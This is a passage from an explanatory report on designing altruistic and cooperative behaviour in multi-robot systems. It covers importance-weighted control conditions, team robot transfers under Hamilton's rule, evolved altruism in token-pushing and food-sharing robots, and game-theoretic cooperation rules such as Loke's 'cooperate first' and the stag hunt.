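A guarantee with a looser bound is still useful because it limits how far short of its destination a robot can end up. If robot 1 never exceeds its condition by more than 7, and both tuning numbers are 1, the weighted total of the Vs must eventually settle at or below 7. In the worst case for robot 2, robot 1 is already at its destination and robot 2 would be stuck about 1.9 metres short of its own, so a delivery robot would fail to make its delivery.

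It might seem that an unimportant robot can do little damage by breaking the rule, because its w_k is small. But

w_k e_k = w_k b_k + Σ_j w_j a_jk

so the damage counts at the importance of the robots that it obstructs. Any of the six ordinary robots could ruin the guarantee in the eight-robot simulation by parking in front of the blue one.

The weights can also cause trouble when every robot complies. Suppose the pharmacy's delivery robot and the contractor's cleaning robot meet in the hospital corridor, and each owner has rated its own robot's goal as ten times more important than the other's. Then r_ij = r_ji = 0.1. Adding the two conditions gives

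b₁ + b₂ + 0.1(a₁₂ + a₂₁) ≤ 0

but the total progress of the pair, counting both equally, is b₁ + b₂ + a₁₂ + a₂₁. The terms no longer cancel, and the total can be as high as 0.9(a₁₂ + a₂₁). If each robot's own term is −1 and each holds the other back by 5, both conditions come to −1 + 0.1 × 5 = −0.5, so both robots are following their rule. Yet each has a φ of −1 + 5 = 4. Both are falling behind, so no choice of importance values would make the weighted total negative.

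Too much concern for the other robot can also fail. If both weights are 10, a robot can accept an own term of 4 to improve the other's progress by 0.5, since 4 − 10 × 0.5 = −1. When both do this, each has a φ of 3.5. Headleand's altruists had a similar problem, as they kept giving up their places for very little benefit.

For two robots, the terms cancel if the two weights multiply to 1. In a larger group, the weights must also be consistent along every chain of robots. If robot A counts B's goal double and B counts C's goal double, A must count C's goal four times. Taking all the weights from one shared list of importance values ensures this.

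Robots without consistent weights can still benefit from helping, but the benefit isn't guaranteed. At the charger, two robots with weights of 0.5 both helped and both gained, because helping took 0.25 from the helper and gave the other robot 1. With weights of 0.1, neither would have helped.

The guarantee holds only if every robot complies and their weights are consistent, but the robots don't have to act alike. When the two robots swapped places, the same condition made the blue one reverse and take the longer route while letting the red one take the shorter route.

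It may also matter how much non-compliance from its neighbours a robot can survive. Butler and Paré (2024), in *Resilience to Non-Compliance in Coupled Cooperating Systems*, calculate this for a related method in which each agent has a safety limit to stay within. An agent works out how much it can do for its own safety and asks its neighbours to do the rest. An agent designed to be cautious asks for more help than it strictly needs. The non-compliance it can absorb is the difference between what it could do and what it told its neighbours it could do.

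Butler and Paré illustrated this with a simulated epidemic in three connected populations, each with its own limit on infections. Partway through, each population lost a fifth of its maximum capacity to speed up recovery. One population went over its limit of 10 per cent infected with less cautious settings but stayed below it with more cautious ones. More cautious settings make the neighbours do extra work even when nothing goes wrong. The simulation tested only a general loss of capacity, not a neighbour that refused to help, and the method assumes that all agents are trying to cooperate.

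### Lending robots between teams

The condition for individual robots has an equivalent for teams. In *Resource Allocation with Multi-Team Collaboration Based on Hamilton’s Rule*, the helper is a team that gives up one of its robots. Each team's performance, F(n), rises with its number of robots *n*, but each extra robot adds no more than the one before. The cost to the donor team *i* and the benefit to the receiving team *j* are

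C_i = F_i(n_i) − F_i(n_i − 1)

B_j = F_j(n_j + 1) − F_j(n_j)

and a robot can move if r_ij B_j > C_i. Suppose losing a robot would cost one team 2 points and an extra robot would bring another team 3. If the teams are equally important, the robot can move. If the donor is twice as important, the weighted benefit is only 1.5 and the robot stays.

Consistent weights also ensure that the rule never recommends transfers in both directions between the same two teams at once. This could happen if the teams' weights did not have to multiply to 1. Suppose two teams would each lose 3 points by giving up a robot and gain 2 by receiving one. With weights of 2 in both directions, each team's weighted benefit would be 4, which is more than the loss of 3, so they could keep exchanging robots with no improvement.

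A team that could help several neighbours chooses the transfer with the biggest net gain, and a team that receives several offers chooses among them the same way. Before any robots move, the algorithm checks that the transfers would raise the teams' combined weighted performance. The researchers prove that this process stops after a finite number of steps and conclude that it ends with the best possible allocation.

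That conclusion seems to hold only if every pair of teams can trade directly. Suppose three equally important teams are in a row and only neighbours can trade. The first would lose 2 points by giving up a robot, the last would gain 3 by receiving one, and the middle team would gain 1 by receiving one or lose 4 by giving one up. Moving a robot from the first team to the last would gain a point overall, but neither step along the way passes the test, so the process stops too early.

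In the simulations, four teams shared 16 robots, and each team had to cover its own area. When the teams were equally important, the team whose area had the most ground worth watching ended up with the most robots. When the areas were identical but the teams had importance values of 1, 2, 6 and 20, more important teams ended up with more robots. The proof assumes that all the robots are identical and that returns diminish. The researchers observed diminishing returns in calculations for this kind of coverage but did not prove them.

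Karam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Altruistic Collaboration in Heterogeneous Multi-Team Systems*, drop that last requirement. When robots have different abilities, a robot's value depends on the other robots in its team. For example, a robot that carries a hose may be worthless to a team that has no pump. They show that finding the best assignment is then NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. The earlier guarantee of the best allocation also no longer applies.

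They therefore trained a neural network on the best single-step assignments, which they could still calculate for training. The network could choose only transfers that passed Hamilton's rule. In five pairs of trials, 15 physical robots fought a modelled fire, once with transfers and once with fixed teams. The robots reached the threshold for stopping the fire in all five trials with transfers and two of the five with fixed teams.

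Five pairs are too few to rule out luck. The network did better in three pairs and tied in the other two. If the methods were equally good, one or the other would win all three by chance a quarter of the time. The comparison also tests moving robots against never moving them, which is a weak test of Hamilton's rule in particular. Karam and colleagues apply the rule to one robot at a time, so it could block the transfer of a hose and a pump that would be useful only together.

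### Giving up some safety margin

In the work on team transfers, importance values stay fixed. *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems*, published in April 2026, makes them depend on how close each robot is to danger. Each robot has a safety margin *h*, which is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. Its importance is

w_i = η_i / h_i

where η_i is a number the designer can raise to favour a particular robot. Suppose η is 1 for two robots whose margins are 0.1 and 0.02. Their importance values are 10 and 50, so the first robot counts the second's safety five times as much as its own. If the margins change places, so do the weights.

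The researchers simulated two robots on a line. Each had to stay within 0.5 units of the centre, but a rule for keeping formation pushed them towards a separation of 1.4 units, which they could reach only if at least one crossed its limit. With η set to 1 for the first robot and 1,000 for the second, the second had a wider range of safe commands than without the altruism condition. Both robots stayed within their limits.

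The first robot in this example gives up room to manoeuvre but never its own safety, because the altruism condition is added to each robot's original safety requirements, which still apply. This extra constraint can only narrow the helper's choices, and in a difficult situation there might be no command that meets all the requirements. The method assumes that this doesn't happen. Two robots on a line are also a very easy test of the method.

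### Sharing out the risk of exploration

The August 2026 work by Butler and colleagues lets robots plan several steps ahead. Each robot's own score rises with the information it gathers and falls when its route overlaps with others or passes near hazards. As the earlier example with values of 40 and 15 showed, a hazard costs a valuable robot more. The relatedness between two robots is again a ratio, with each robot's value λ in place of the importance of its goal:

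r_ij = λ_j / λ_i

A robot chooses the route that maximises its own score plus the weighted scores of the others. The robots take turns to do this and broadcast their new plans. Multiplying a robot's combined score by its own value gives

Φ = Σ_i λ_i u_i

where u_i is robot *i*'s own score. Φ is the same for every robot. Any change of route that improves one robot's combined score therefore also improves the team's total, and the total never falls as the robots take turns.

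Reaching the best possible total is harder. The proof requires Φ to be jointly concave, meaning it has a single peak. Otherwise, the robots can get stuck with plans that no robot can improve alone, even though several could do better by changing their plans together.

The formula multiplies a robot's risk by λ twice, once in the robot's own score and again in the team's total, and the researchers do not discuss the odd side effects. The same hazard counts about seven times as much for a robot worth 40 as for one worth 15, although the first robot is less than three times as valuable. Information also counts for more when a more valuable robot collects it, even though the map is the same whoever draws it. This extra weight partly works against sending the less valuable robots to explore.

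Butler and colleagues ran 50 simulations of four robots for each of five combinations of robot values and risk settings. The altruistic planner left about as much of the map uncertain as a selfish one. Its most consistent advantage was keeping the robots further apart. When the team included high-value robots or a mixture of values, it also reduced the total risk weighted by value. The trials differed only in small random changes to the initial plans, so it is hard to say how the planner would do on other maps. A run with real wheeled robots confirmed that the planner was fast enough to use, but the comparison with selfish planning comes from the simulations.

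Even with no gain in coverage, shifting the risk may be exactly what an owner wants if some of the robots carry expensive sensors.

### Altruism or a priority order

An engineer could reasonably say that all this is just a priority order. The designer decides that the blue robot matters most, the others get out of its way, and calling it altruism adds nothing. Drivers pull over for ambulances because traffic law requires it, and we don't need Hamilton's rule to explain why.

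In the eight-robot simulation, the importance weights work almost like a strict priority order, because one robot is a million times more important than the rest. Less extreme weights work differently. Under a strict priority order, a more important robot never gives way to a less important one, but with importance values of 4 and 1, it gives way whenever the other robot would gain more than four times what it would lose. It might wait one second to save the other robot ten, but not to save it two. When importance depends on the safety margin, the less important robot can also become the more important one during a run.

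The exploration work suggests a better objection, because each robot's combined score there is the team's total divided by that robot's own value. Dividing by a fixed number doesn't change which route is best, so all the robots are maximising the same thing. On this view, the robots are parts of one optimiser, and a low-value robot near a hazard is not being altruistic.

This fairly describes how the robots choose. But the definition of altruism given at the start depends only on an act's effects, and a robot that makes a sacrifice loses just as much if its designer arranged it in advance.

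The objection is right on one point. The designer makes the hardest decision, the choice of weights, before the robots start moving. None of these experiments tests whether the designer chose the right weights. Butler and colleagues suggest that future weights could depend on a robot's remaining energy or state of repair.

When the robots have several owners, the owners must negotiate the weights, because the guarantee requires one consistent set. The contractor whose cleaning robot has the lowest importance in the corridor would be agreeing to have it reverse more often than any other robot.

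## Evolved altruism and similarity between robots

Robots can also become altruistic without anyone writing a rule or choosing weights for them. In evolutionary robotics, researchers start with random controllers, let the robots attempt a task and breed from those that score best. Whether a group bred this way becomes altruistic or selfish depends largely on how similar its robots are. This similarity is a statistical relationship between control programs, and robots can have it without sharing an ethical rule, so these experiments don't show that altruism requires one.

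### How a controller evolves

Each robot has a small neural network that turns sensor readings into wheel speeds. The robot's *genome* is a list of numbers that sets the strengths of the connections carrying those readings through the network. Changing one number might make the robot turn away from walls more sharply, or drive straight into them.

The first generation's genomes are random numbers, so its robots move aimlessly. The researchers put the robots into groups, run several trials and score each robot. They then pick parents at random in proportion to their scores, so a robot with six points is twice as likely to be picked as one with three. Each new genome is a copy of one parent's or a combination of two, with occasional random changes called mutations. The researchers put robots with the new genomes into new groups and repeat the cycle for hundreds of generations.

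The researchers also decide how to make up the groups. They can give every robot a different genome, or copy one genome into a whole team to make clones. The procedure does not reward helping for its own sake.

Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, calls the process robot husbandry because the researchers decide what to breed for, as farmers do. He considers it a weak model of natural evolution, partly because the arenas are bare and the generations few. But he thinks it can test specific ideas about how a trait evolves, and altruism is one of his main examples.

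### Small tokens or large ones

In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) bred the token-pushing robots used earlier in this report to distinguish cooperation from altruism. A small token earned a point for one robot, and a large token earned a point for each of the ten. Each population had 100 teams and evolved for 300 generations, and the researchers repeated every version of the experiment 20 times.

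When the arena held six small tokens and four large ones, teams of clones delivered a higher proportion of the large tokens. Teams of unrelated robots, bred according to their individual scores, delivered most of the small tokens and very few of the large ones.

Suppose a mutation makes a robot more likely to push large tokens. In a team of unrelated robots, its nine team-mates gain as much from each large token as it does, and they probably don't carry the mutation. The mutant also misses small tokens that it could have kept for itself, so it leaves fewer descendants than its team-mates. In a team of clones, all ten robots carry the mutation, and each large token adds ten points to the total for their shared genome.

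The researchers also varied what they selected. They bred either from the best individuals or from the teams with the best total scores.

| Team | Selection by | Only small tokens | Only large tokens | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Individual score | Good | Best | Best, with a higher proportion of large tokens |
| Clones | Team score | Good | Best | Best, with a higher proportion of large tokens |
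| Unrelated | Individual score | Best | Lower | Lower, with a higher proportion of small tokens |
| Unrelated | Team score | Worst | Lower | Lower, with a higher proportion of large tokens |

For clones, the method of selection made no difference, because a genome's chance of reproducing depended on the combined score of its ten carriers either way. Unrelated robots did better than clones with small tokens because their populations tried 1,000 genomes per generation, while the clones' populations tried only 100. This lead disappeared when the researchers equalized the numbers.

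The bottom row is the most relevant to the question of shared rules, because it shows that altruism evolved without similarity. These robots were unrelated, yet they pushed large tokens at the expense of their own scores because only the team's score counted. The teams still performed poorly, since a clumsy robot in a good team could reproduce, while a skilful one in a bad team might not.

Similarity also had an advantage unrelated to altruism. With only large tokens in the arena, the best teams of clones scored up to 70 per cent more than the best teams of unrelated robots. The researchers then credited large tokens only to the robots that pushed them and evened out the number of genomes, but the clones stayed ahead. Waibel and colleagues suggest that this is because a clone has to coordinate with only one type of partner, while an unrelated robot has to coordinate with nine types that change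 every generation.

A further experiment showed how quickly helping can decline. For 300 generations, unrelated robots were selected by individual score, and when two of them delivered a large token, they received five points each. Pushing large tokens was then cooperation, because the two pushers received all the points, and the teams collected a higher proportion of large tokens than of small ones. The researchers then changed the reward for a large token to one point for each of the ten robots. The token was still worth ten points to the team, but pushing it had become altruistic. By generation 500, the robots were collecting a higher proportion of small tokens, and the average robot was scoring less than before the change. Some helping remained, probably because the simple controllers could not reliably tell the two sizes apart.

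The researchers recommend clones as the safe choice for tasks that need cooperation but not specialists. They did not test any tasks that need specialists. Winfield counts the small differences between real robots among the experiment's strengths, but the researchers did all the breeding in simulation and put only the finished controllers into real robots.

### Testing Hamilton's rule

The token experiments compared clones with unrelated robots, but Hamilton's rule also gives predictions for intermediate degrees of relatedness. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested these predictions in simulation with a simpler choice in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*. Eight robots shared an arena with eight food items. When a robot pushed an item to the white wall, one output of its neural network determined whether it kept or shared the item. Keeping it earned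 the robot *c* points, while sharing it earned that robot nothing and split *b* points equally among the other seven.

Each population had 1,600 robots in 200 groups and evolved for 500 generations. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and ran each of the 25 combinations in 20 separate populations. The lowest ratio was 0.01 because, at zero, unrelated robots would have gained nothing by collecting food, and many populations would have died out.

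They set relatedness by mixing clones. For a relatedness of about 0.25, they used three genomes, giving one to three robots, another to three more and the last to the remaining two. A robot in either trio has two clones among its seven companions, and a robot in the pair has one. The chance that a companion is a clone, averaged over the group, is

(3 × 2 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (8 × 7) = 14/56 = 0.25

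Each robot's companions in this group are either clones of it or unrelated to it, so no two robots are a quarter similar. The robots cannot tell which companions are clones, so a robot that shares food may help either a clone or an unrelated robot.

Hamilton's rule predicts that sharing will spread when relatedness (*r*) is greater than *c*/*b*. At every ratio, most robots ended up sharing when relatedness was above the ratio and keeping their food when it was below. Mutations always left a few exceptions.

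The five levels of relatedness were about 0.25 apart, too far to show exactly where the switch happens. Better evidence comes from populations in which relatedness equalled the ratio, so that sharing and keeping should have been equally good for a genome. Average sharing in these populations stayed close to its starting value of one half, but individual populations drifted in different directions. Their variance, on a standardised scale, was 0.204, compared with 0.018 in populations above the threshold and 0.015 in those below it.

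Evolved robots were a harder test of Hamilton's rule than a calculation on paper, because simple versions of the rule assume that mutations have small, independent effects. The rule still predicted when altruism would evolve in Waibel and colleagues' robots, even though many mutations broke this assumption. When the researchers altered single genes, over 40 per cent of the changes shifted a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter, and in nearly 60 per cent of cases the effect of a mutation depended on another gene.

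The payoffs, however, were very simple. A shared item brought the same benefit whatever the other robots did, and the researchers acknowledge that this is rarely true for animals. It is also not true for robots pushing large tokens. A robot pushing one alone achieves nothing, so the benefit of pushing depends on whether another robot joins in, and there is no fixed *b* to put into the formula.

### How similar is similar enough

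If a robot loses 1 point by sharing and the others gain 5, altruism spreads once relatedness exceeds 1/5, or 0.2. If the others gain only 1.1, relatedness has to exceed about 0.91. The table applies the rule to groups of eight. The group of four pairs was not in the experiment and is added as an example.

| Robots sharing each genome | Relatedness | Weighted benefit if b = 5 | Weighted benefit if b = 1.1 |
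|---|---|---|---|
| Eight different genomes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2 and 2 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| 3, 3 and 2 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.28 |
| 6, 1 and 1 | 0.54 | 2.68 | 0.59 |
| 7 and 1 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 0.83 |
| All eight the same | 1 | 5 | 1.1 |

Altruism spreads when the benefit of helping, weighted by the robots' genetic similarity, exceeds the cost of 1. A group with three different genomes is similar enough if helping is very useful, but if it is barely useful, one genetically different robot among seven clones stops altruism from spreading.

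### From selection to design

These thresholds describe when altruism survives selection, not when it benefits the group. Suppose a robot can keep an item for 1 point or share it to give other robots 2 points in total. Altruism then needs a relatedness above 0.5, so it will die out in a group made up of two trios and a pair. As the robots evolve to keep their items, the group earns 1 point per item instead of the 2 it would earn through sharing.

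An owner of all eight robots could avoid this by programming them to share. If the robots' programs don't compete for a place in the next generation, relatedness doesn't matter and helpful robots stay helpful. Researchers who breed robots need clones to get altruism only if they reward individuals. The token experiment showed that unrelated robots can also evolve altruism when the team is scored as a whole.

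Selection can resume after the robots are deployed, however. An owner might regularly copy the program of the robot with the best individual record onto the others. A robot that gives up its charging place for another will then have a worse record than the robot it helped, so its program will tend to disappear. The owner would be unintentionally repeating the token experiment, and could prevent this loss by judging the robots on their combined results.

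A designer can also set relatedness directly, as Butler and Egerstedt do by giving their robots weights. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, did so for 64 software agents that learn by trial and error. They gave each agent a different label of six "genes", each with two possible values. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, and each agent's reward was its own payoff plus its opponent's payoff multiplied by the fraction of genes they shared. The agents could tell their opponents apart but could not see their opponents' genes.

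The agents learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity was above *c*/*b*, as Hamilton's rule predicts. If the benefit is five times the cost, an agent should cooperate with 56 of the other 63 agents and refuse the seven that share at most one of its genes. When the researchers removed the opponents' payoffs from the reward, all the agents stopped cooperating.

In a second experiment, the agents could not tell their opponents apart, so they had to treat them all alike. They cooperated more when most of their opponents had the same genes as they did. This matches the result for the food-sharing robots, which also had to help everyone or no one.

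All 64 agents used the same learning method and the same reward formula. Their genes determined only how much each agent's reward depended on each of the others. Two agents could therefore be completely unrelated while running the same program.

The installed weights also differ from relatedness in the food-sharing experiment. Two random labels match at half their genes on average, so a typical stranger gets a weight of about 0.5. The food-sharing robots' relatedness counts only similarity above the population average, so a typical stranger gets 0. Generosity towards strangers would therefore probably not survive if the agents had to compete to reproduce. Rosseau and colleagues plan to add reproduction to their experiments.

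### The same genome without the same rule

Evolutionary relatedness measures how similar the robots in a group are relative to the whole population, so it is a poor guide to whether they share a rule. After 500 generations, nearly all the robots in the unrelated groups kept their food. They followed the same rule in practice, and their genomes might well have become quite similar. Their relatedness was still zero because robots in the same group were no more similar than robots in different groups. The same would be true of a hospital's robots if every hospital bought from the same manufacturer.

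Floreano and Keller describe experiments in which robots could light up to show others where food was, but doing so increased competition for it. Related robots evolved this signal, while unrelated robots selected individually never did. Even identical genomes don't guarantee this kind of help, though. A recent experiment with clones had mixed results, even though signalling had almost no downside for the robots.

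In *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) simulated pairs of small wheeled robots in a square arena. The feeding area had room for both robots, but a robot could detect it only by driving over it. Each robot could send a signal that contained no message but revealed the direction it came from. Both robots in a pair had the same genome, and selection depended on the average time they spent in the feeding area. These conditions strongly favour helping. Montes-Gonzalez ran the experiment three times in an arena one metre wide and three times in one 1.5 metres wide.

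| What evolved | Fraction of time on food, small arena | Fraction of time on food, large arena |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling while on the food | 0.588 | 0.551 |
| No signalling | 0.574 | 0.387 |
| Signalling almost constantly while off the food | 0.600 | 0.229 |

Each strategy evolved once in each arena. In the small arena they worked about equally well, but in the large one, robots that signalled from the food did much better. The pair that never signalled in the large arena could have gained from signalling, and the two robots had no conflict of interest. Montes-Gonzalez cites earlier research to explain this. A signal is useless until another robot responds to it, and there is nothing to respond to until a robot sends one. Three runs per arena are too few to tell how often this happens.

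A lack of signalling can also be harmless. In a separate run, robots with a compass that pointed to the food spent 93 per cent of their time on the food, and signalling disappeared because neither robot had useful information to give the other.

Installing the same rule in both robots can hinder helping. Montes-Gonzalez gave some pairs hand-written reflexes for exploring and for avoiding obstacles. The avoidance reflex treated the other robot as an obstacle, which was a problem when both needed to be in the same place. These pairs spent only about a quarter of their time on the food, although most of the lost time seems to have come from the reflexes interrupting the robots' search. When the priority of each reflex could evolve too, the avoidance reflex became weaker in all three runs, and the robots spent about 36 per cent of their time on the food.

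Montes-Gonzalez did not pair robots from different runs. The results suggest that if a robot bred to signal from the food met one that signals almost constantly while still searching, the first would probably take the other's signal to mean food and follow it around an empty arena. Both robots evolved to benefit their partners, but they would not share a meaning for the signal.

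## What it means for all robots to follow the same rule

"Follow the same rule" can mean at least four things, and a group of robots can fit one meaning without fitting the others. Whether robots like Montes-Gonzalez's follow the same rule therefore depends on the meaning.

In the strictest sense, following the same rule means that every robot runs identical instructions, though the robots can still end up with different jobs. *Pattern Formation for Fat Robots with Lights* (2023) describes robots that look alike, have no memory and need to choose a leader. Each of the *n* robots flips a coin with a 1/*n* chance of success and changes the colour of its light if it fails. If exactly one robot still has the original colour, it becomes the leader. Otherwise they all try again.

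Robots can also share one rule but have different roles or weights. In *GameChat* (2025), two robots meet in a tight space, one on its way to a hospital and the other to a grocery store. Neither knows how urgent the other's errand is, so they exchange messages in ordinary language, and the robot with the more urgent errand goes first. Butler and Egerstedt's blue robot also followed the same rule as the robot it made way for, and reversed because its own goal was less important.

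Robots in a group can follow different rules but share one objective. When Waibel and colleagues bred unrelated robots based only on their team's total score, each robot had its own genome and steered in its own way. Similarly, a laboratory might want the same thing from two mail robots, even though one leaves the charger at half charge and the other, an older robot, leaves after twenty minutes.

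Finally, robots may meet only a common minimum standard of behavior. In *Designed to Cooperate*, Seng Loke (2021) imagines delivery and cleaning robots that make way for each other, and robots from different manufacturers that move in single file where a walkway narrows. Otherwise, each robot does its own job in its own way.

Robots that follow the same rule can still have different goals. Two delivery robots with different owners could both follow the instruction "get my owner's parcels there first" and block each other.

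### Two robots at a doorway

Suppose two identical robots meet at a doorway wide enough for only one. If both follow the rule "always give way", neither gets through. If both follow the rule "always go", they jam in the doorway, so the generous rule fails as badly as the selfish one.

*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) proves that if processes in equivalent positions start in the same state and run the same code without randomness, they can stay in step forever, so that when one declares itself the leader, all the others do too. *On the Self-stabilization of Mobile Robots in Graphs* (2007) reaches the same conclusion for mobile agents, even with unlimited memory, so better computers would not get the two robots through the door.

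Chance would. Suppose each robot goes with probability 1/2 in each round. Both go a quarter of the time, bump into each other and back off. Both wait another quarter of the time. In the remaining half of the rounds, exactly one goes, so the expected wait is

1 / (1/2) = 2 rounds

The robots are still stuck after five rounds about 3 per cent of the time, and no number of rounds guarantees success. If bumps are harmful, the robots can go less often, each with a probability of 1/4 per round. Exactly one then goes in three eighths of the rounds, so the expected wait rises to about 2.7 rounds, but the expected number of bumps falls from a half to a sixth.

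Coin flips also work in a crowd. If each of *n* robots goes with probability 1/*n*, the chance that exactly one goes is

(1 − 1/n)^(n − 1)

which is 39 per cent for ten robots and never falls below about 37 per cent. Even a large crowd therefore needs fewer than three rounds on average to pick the first robot through, provided the robots know how many of them there are.

With right-of-way tags, each robot has a number, and the robot with the lower number goes first, so there is no delay in deciding. Both robots still follow the same rule, but one goes and the other waits because their numbers differ. The drawback is that the robot with the lowest number always goes first, however trivial its errand. Giving priority to the more urgent errand, as in *GameChat*, avoids this but requires the robots to talk to each other and be honest about how urgent their errands are.

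Sometimes an identical rule works without tags or chance. Two robots that meet in a wide corridor can pass each other if both keep right, because one robot's right is the other's left. Keeping left would work equally well, as long as both robots did it. If one keeps right and the other keeps left, they end up face to face.

Real robots always differ slightly, but small differences do not necessarily break a tie. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) treats two robots as symmetrical even if their speeds are only nearly equal. To break the tie, one robot must be fast enough to clear the crossing before the other arrives. If both are two metres away and the leader needs another metre to clear it, the leader must travel about one and a half times as fast as the other.

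### Loke's case for robots that cooperate by design

A designer who owns both robots can simply install the tags. Loke is concerned with robots whose owners have no such common designer, and argues that all of them should be built to cooperate. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Machines with different owners and goals will increasingly share public spaces such as roads, car parks and walkways.
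2. Space is scarce there, so the machines will get in the way of one another and of people.
3. Cooperation would relieve many of these problems, often to the benefit of every machine involved.
4. Regulations can govern some of this behaviour, but the machines also need to be aware of one another and help one another.
5. "Cooperate first" is a rule that everyone could want everyone to follow, so it is a good candidate for an ethical rule.
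6. Designers should therefore build machines that try to cooperate first and consider alternatives only if there are problems.

Some evidence already supports the second step. San Francisco severely restricted delivery robots on its pavements, and people have forced security robots off the street. For the third, Loke cites research on cars. Drivers could each benefit if their cars helped one another find parking, and groups of cars that planned their routes together could all arrive earlier.

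In these examples everyone gains, so an owner has a selfish reason to want a cooperative car. But Loke's list of good behaviour also includes robots that accept a longer journey to leave room for pedestrians, and robots that help one that has broken down. The helper loses by these acts and may never get anything back. Loke acknowledges that cooperating can be ethical but disadvantageous. The third step doesn't support these altruistic acts, so the argument for them depends almost entirely on the fifth.

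That step comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on principles they could want to be universal laws. Loke draws two principles from this idea.

### Where the two principles part

Besides "cooperate first", Loke's other principle is that a robot should ask which strategy it would want all the robots to play. Loke calls this the K-question. It draws on the economist John Roemer, who argues in *How We Cooperate* (2019) that cooperating players take the actions they would like others to take. By contrast, a player in a Nash equilibrium asks only what is best for itself, given what the others are doing.

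The two principles agree whenever cooperation brings the best result. Suppose two robots can carry a large crate together for 2 points each, or carry small parcels separately for 3 points each. Robots that cooperate first carry the crate, while robots that ask the K-question carry the parcels and are both better off. But robots need to know what the alternatives are worth to answer the K-question, and they can cooperate first without that information.

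At the doorway, the answer to the K-question depends on which strategies the designer lets the robots consider. If they can choose only "go" or "wait", neither choice works well when both robots make it. If they can choose a probability *x* of going, the probability that exactly one goes is 2*x*(1 − *x*), which is highest at *x* = 1/2, so the answer is the coin flip. If they also have numbered tags, the answer is "lower number first".

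Asking what everyone should do is harder when the robots differ. Loke notes that each robot may have its own table of payoffs and so reach a different answer. According to slides by Roemer (2018), when people have different preferences, there is generally no single action that each would choose for everybody. He therefore has each player ask instead whether it would like to multiply everyone's contribution by the same number. If one robot spends ten minutes clearing a walkway and another spends two, each asks whether it would prefer both to do, say, a fifth more or a fifth less. The contributions are in equilibrium when no player wants any such change.

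Roemer shows that these equilibria are efficient in a broad class of games, which means that nobody can gain without someone else losing. The robots no longer have to take the same action to follow the same rule. They can have different roles and make different contributions, as long as they all apply the same test to those contributions.

### The stag hunt

To test both principles, Loke uses a game from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose two delivery robots find a fallen bin blocking a walkway. If both push, they clear the way and get *p* points each. A robot that takes a detour gets *q*, whatever the other does. A robot that pushes alone wastes its time and gets *r*. In *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, Skyrms (2004) gives the hunters payoffs equivalent to *p* = 4, *q* = 3 and *r*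 = 0.

| | Other robot pushes | Other robot takes the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 4 each | 0 for pushing, 3 for the detour |
| Take the detour | 3 for the detour, 0 for pushing | 3 each |

Both principles recommend pushing. If both robots push, neither gains by switching alone, because the detour would bring it 3 instead of 4. But both taking the detour is also an equilibrium, since a robot that started pushing alone would drop from 3 to 0. The robots can therefore be stuck not cooperating even though both would prefer to cooperate. Loke says that cooperation is clearly the best strategy in this game, which is true for the pair, but one robot's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

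How much cooperation should a robot expect before it pushes? If a share *s* of the robots push and it meets one at random, pushing brings *sp* + (1 − *s*)*r* on average. This is at least as good as the detour when

s ≥ (q − r)/(p − r) = (3 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 0.75

Pushing is worth only 2.4 points on average if 60 per cent of the robots push, but 3.6 if 90 per cent do.

A cautious robot that thought the other equally likely to push or not would take the detour. If robots switch to whichever action is doing better, Skyrms's analysis implies that a population with fewer than 75 per cent pushers will end up with none, and one with more than 75 per cent will end up with only pushers. If robots also make rare random changes, a large population will spend almost all its time without cooperation in the long run, because far fewer random changes are needed to tip it away from cooperation than towards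 it.

In a series of experiments that Skyrms describes, stag hunting, the cooperative option, was the most common choice in the first round. Groups then mostly moved toward or away from stag hunting depending on their starting mix of choices. A robot designer has an advantage because they can choose that mix.

Larger jobs require much more trust. Suppose it takes ten robots to move an obstacle, with the same payoffs. A robot benefits from joining in only if all nine others do, so *s*⁹ has to be at least 0.75, which means each of the others must be about 97 per cent likely to cooperate. Skyrms credits David Hume with seeing in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people can't.

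Designers can also lower the threshold by making failed cooperation cheaper. Loke's principle tells a robot to cooperate *first*, and it can change its mind if that doesn't work. If a robot pushes for a few seconds, notices that nobody has joined it and takes the detour, it might still get 2 points. The threshold is then

(3 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 0.5

so trying to cooperate is worthwhile even if only half the other robots do the same.

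None of this would give a robot at the charger a selfish reason to help, because it does better by staying put even if every other robot helps. Under the K-question, it should still help, because all the robots gain if all of them help. But in this game the robots need a reason to give up something they could have kept, as well as trust in one another.

### Asking the question among selfish robots

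A robot that asks the K-question may have to share a walkway with robots that don't. Sloev and Lianos (2026) show in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* that the outcome depends on exactly how the first robot asks the question.

In their game, two players contribute to something that benefits both. Loke's example of robots that collect data for a shared city map would fit. Suppose each unit of data gives both robots 1 point, and a robot that contributes *x* units loses *x*²/2 points. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern of the game. A selfish robot contributes 1 unit whatever the other does, because contributing more would lose it more points than it gained. Two selfish robots get 1.5 points each. If both contributed 2 units, they would get 2 points each, which is the best they can do with equal contributions.

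A Kantian robot uses Roemer's test, asking whether it would like to multiply both contributions by the same number. When it meets a selfish robot, it settles on a contribution of about 1.62. It then does worse than either robot would if both were selfish, while the selfish robot does better.

Sloev and Lianos suggest multiplying only the part of each contribution that exceeds the selfish level. A selfish robot contributes nothing above that level, so multiplying its excess still gives zero. The Kantian robot's calculation can then no longer assume that the other robot would contribute more, so the Kantian robot contributes 1 unit too.

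| Who meets | Points if the test covers the whole contribution | Points if the test covers only the extra |
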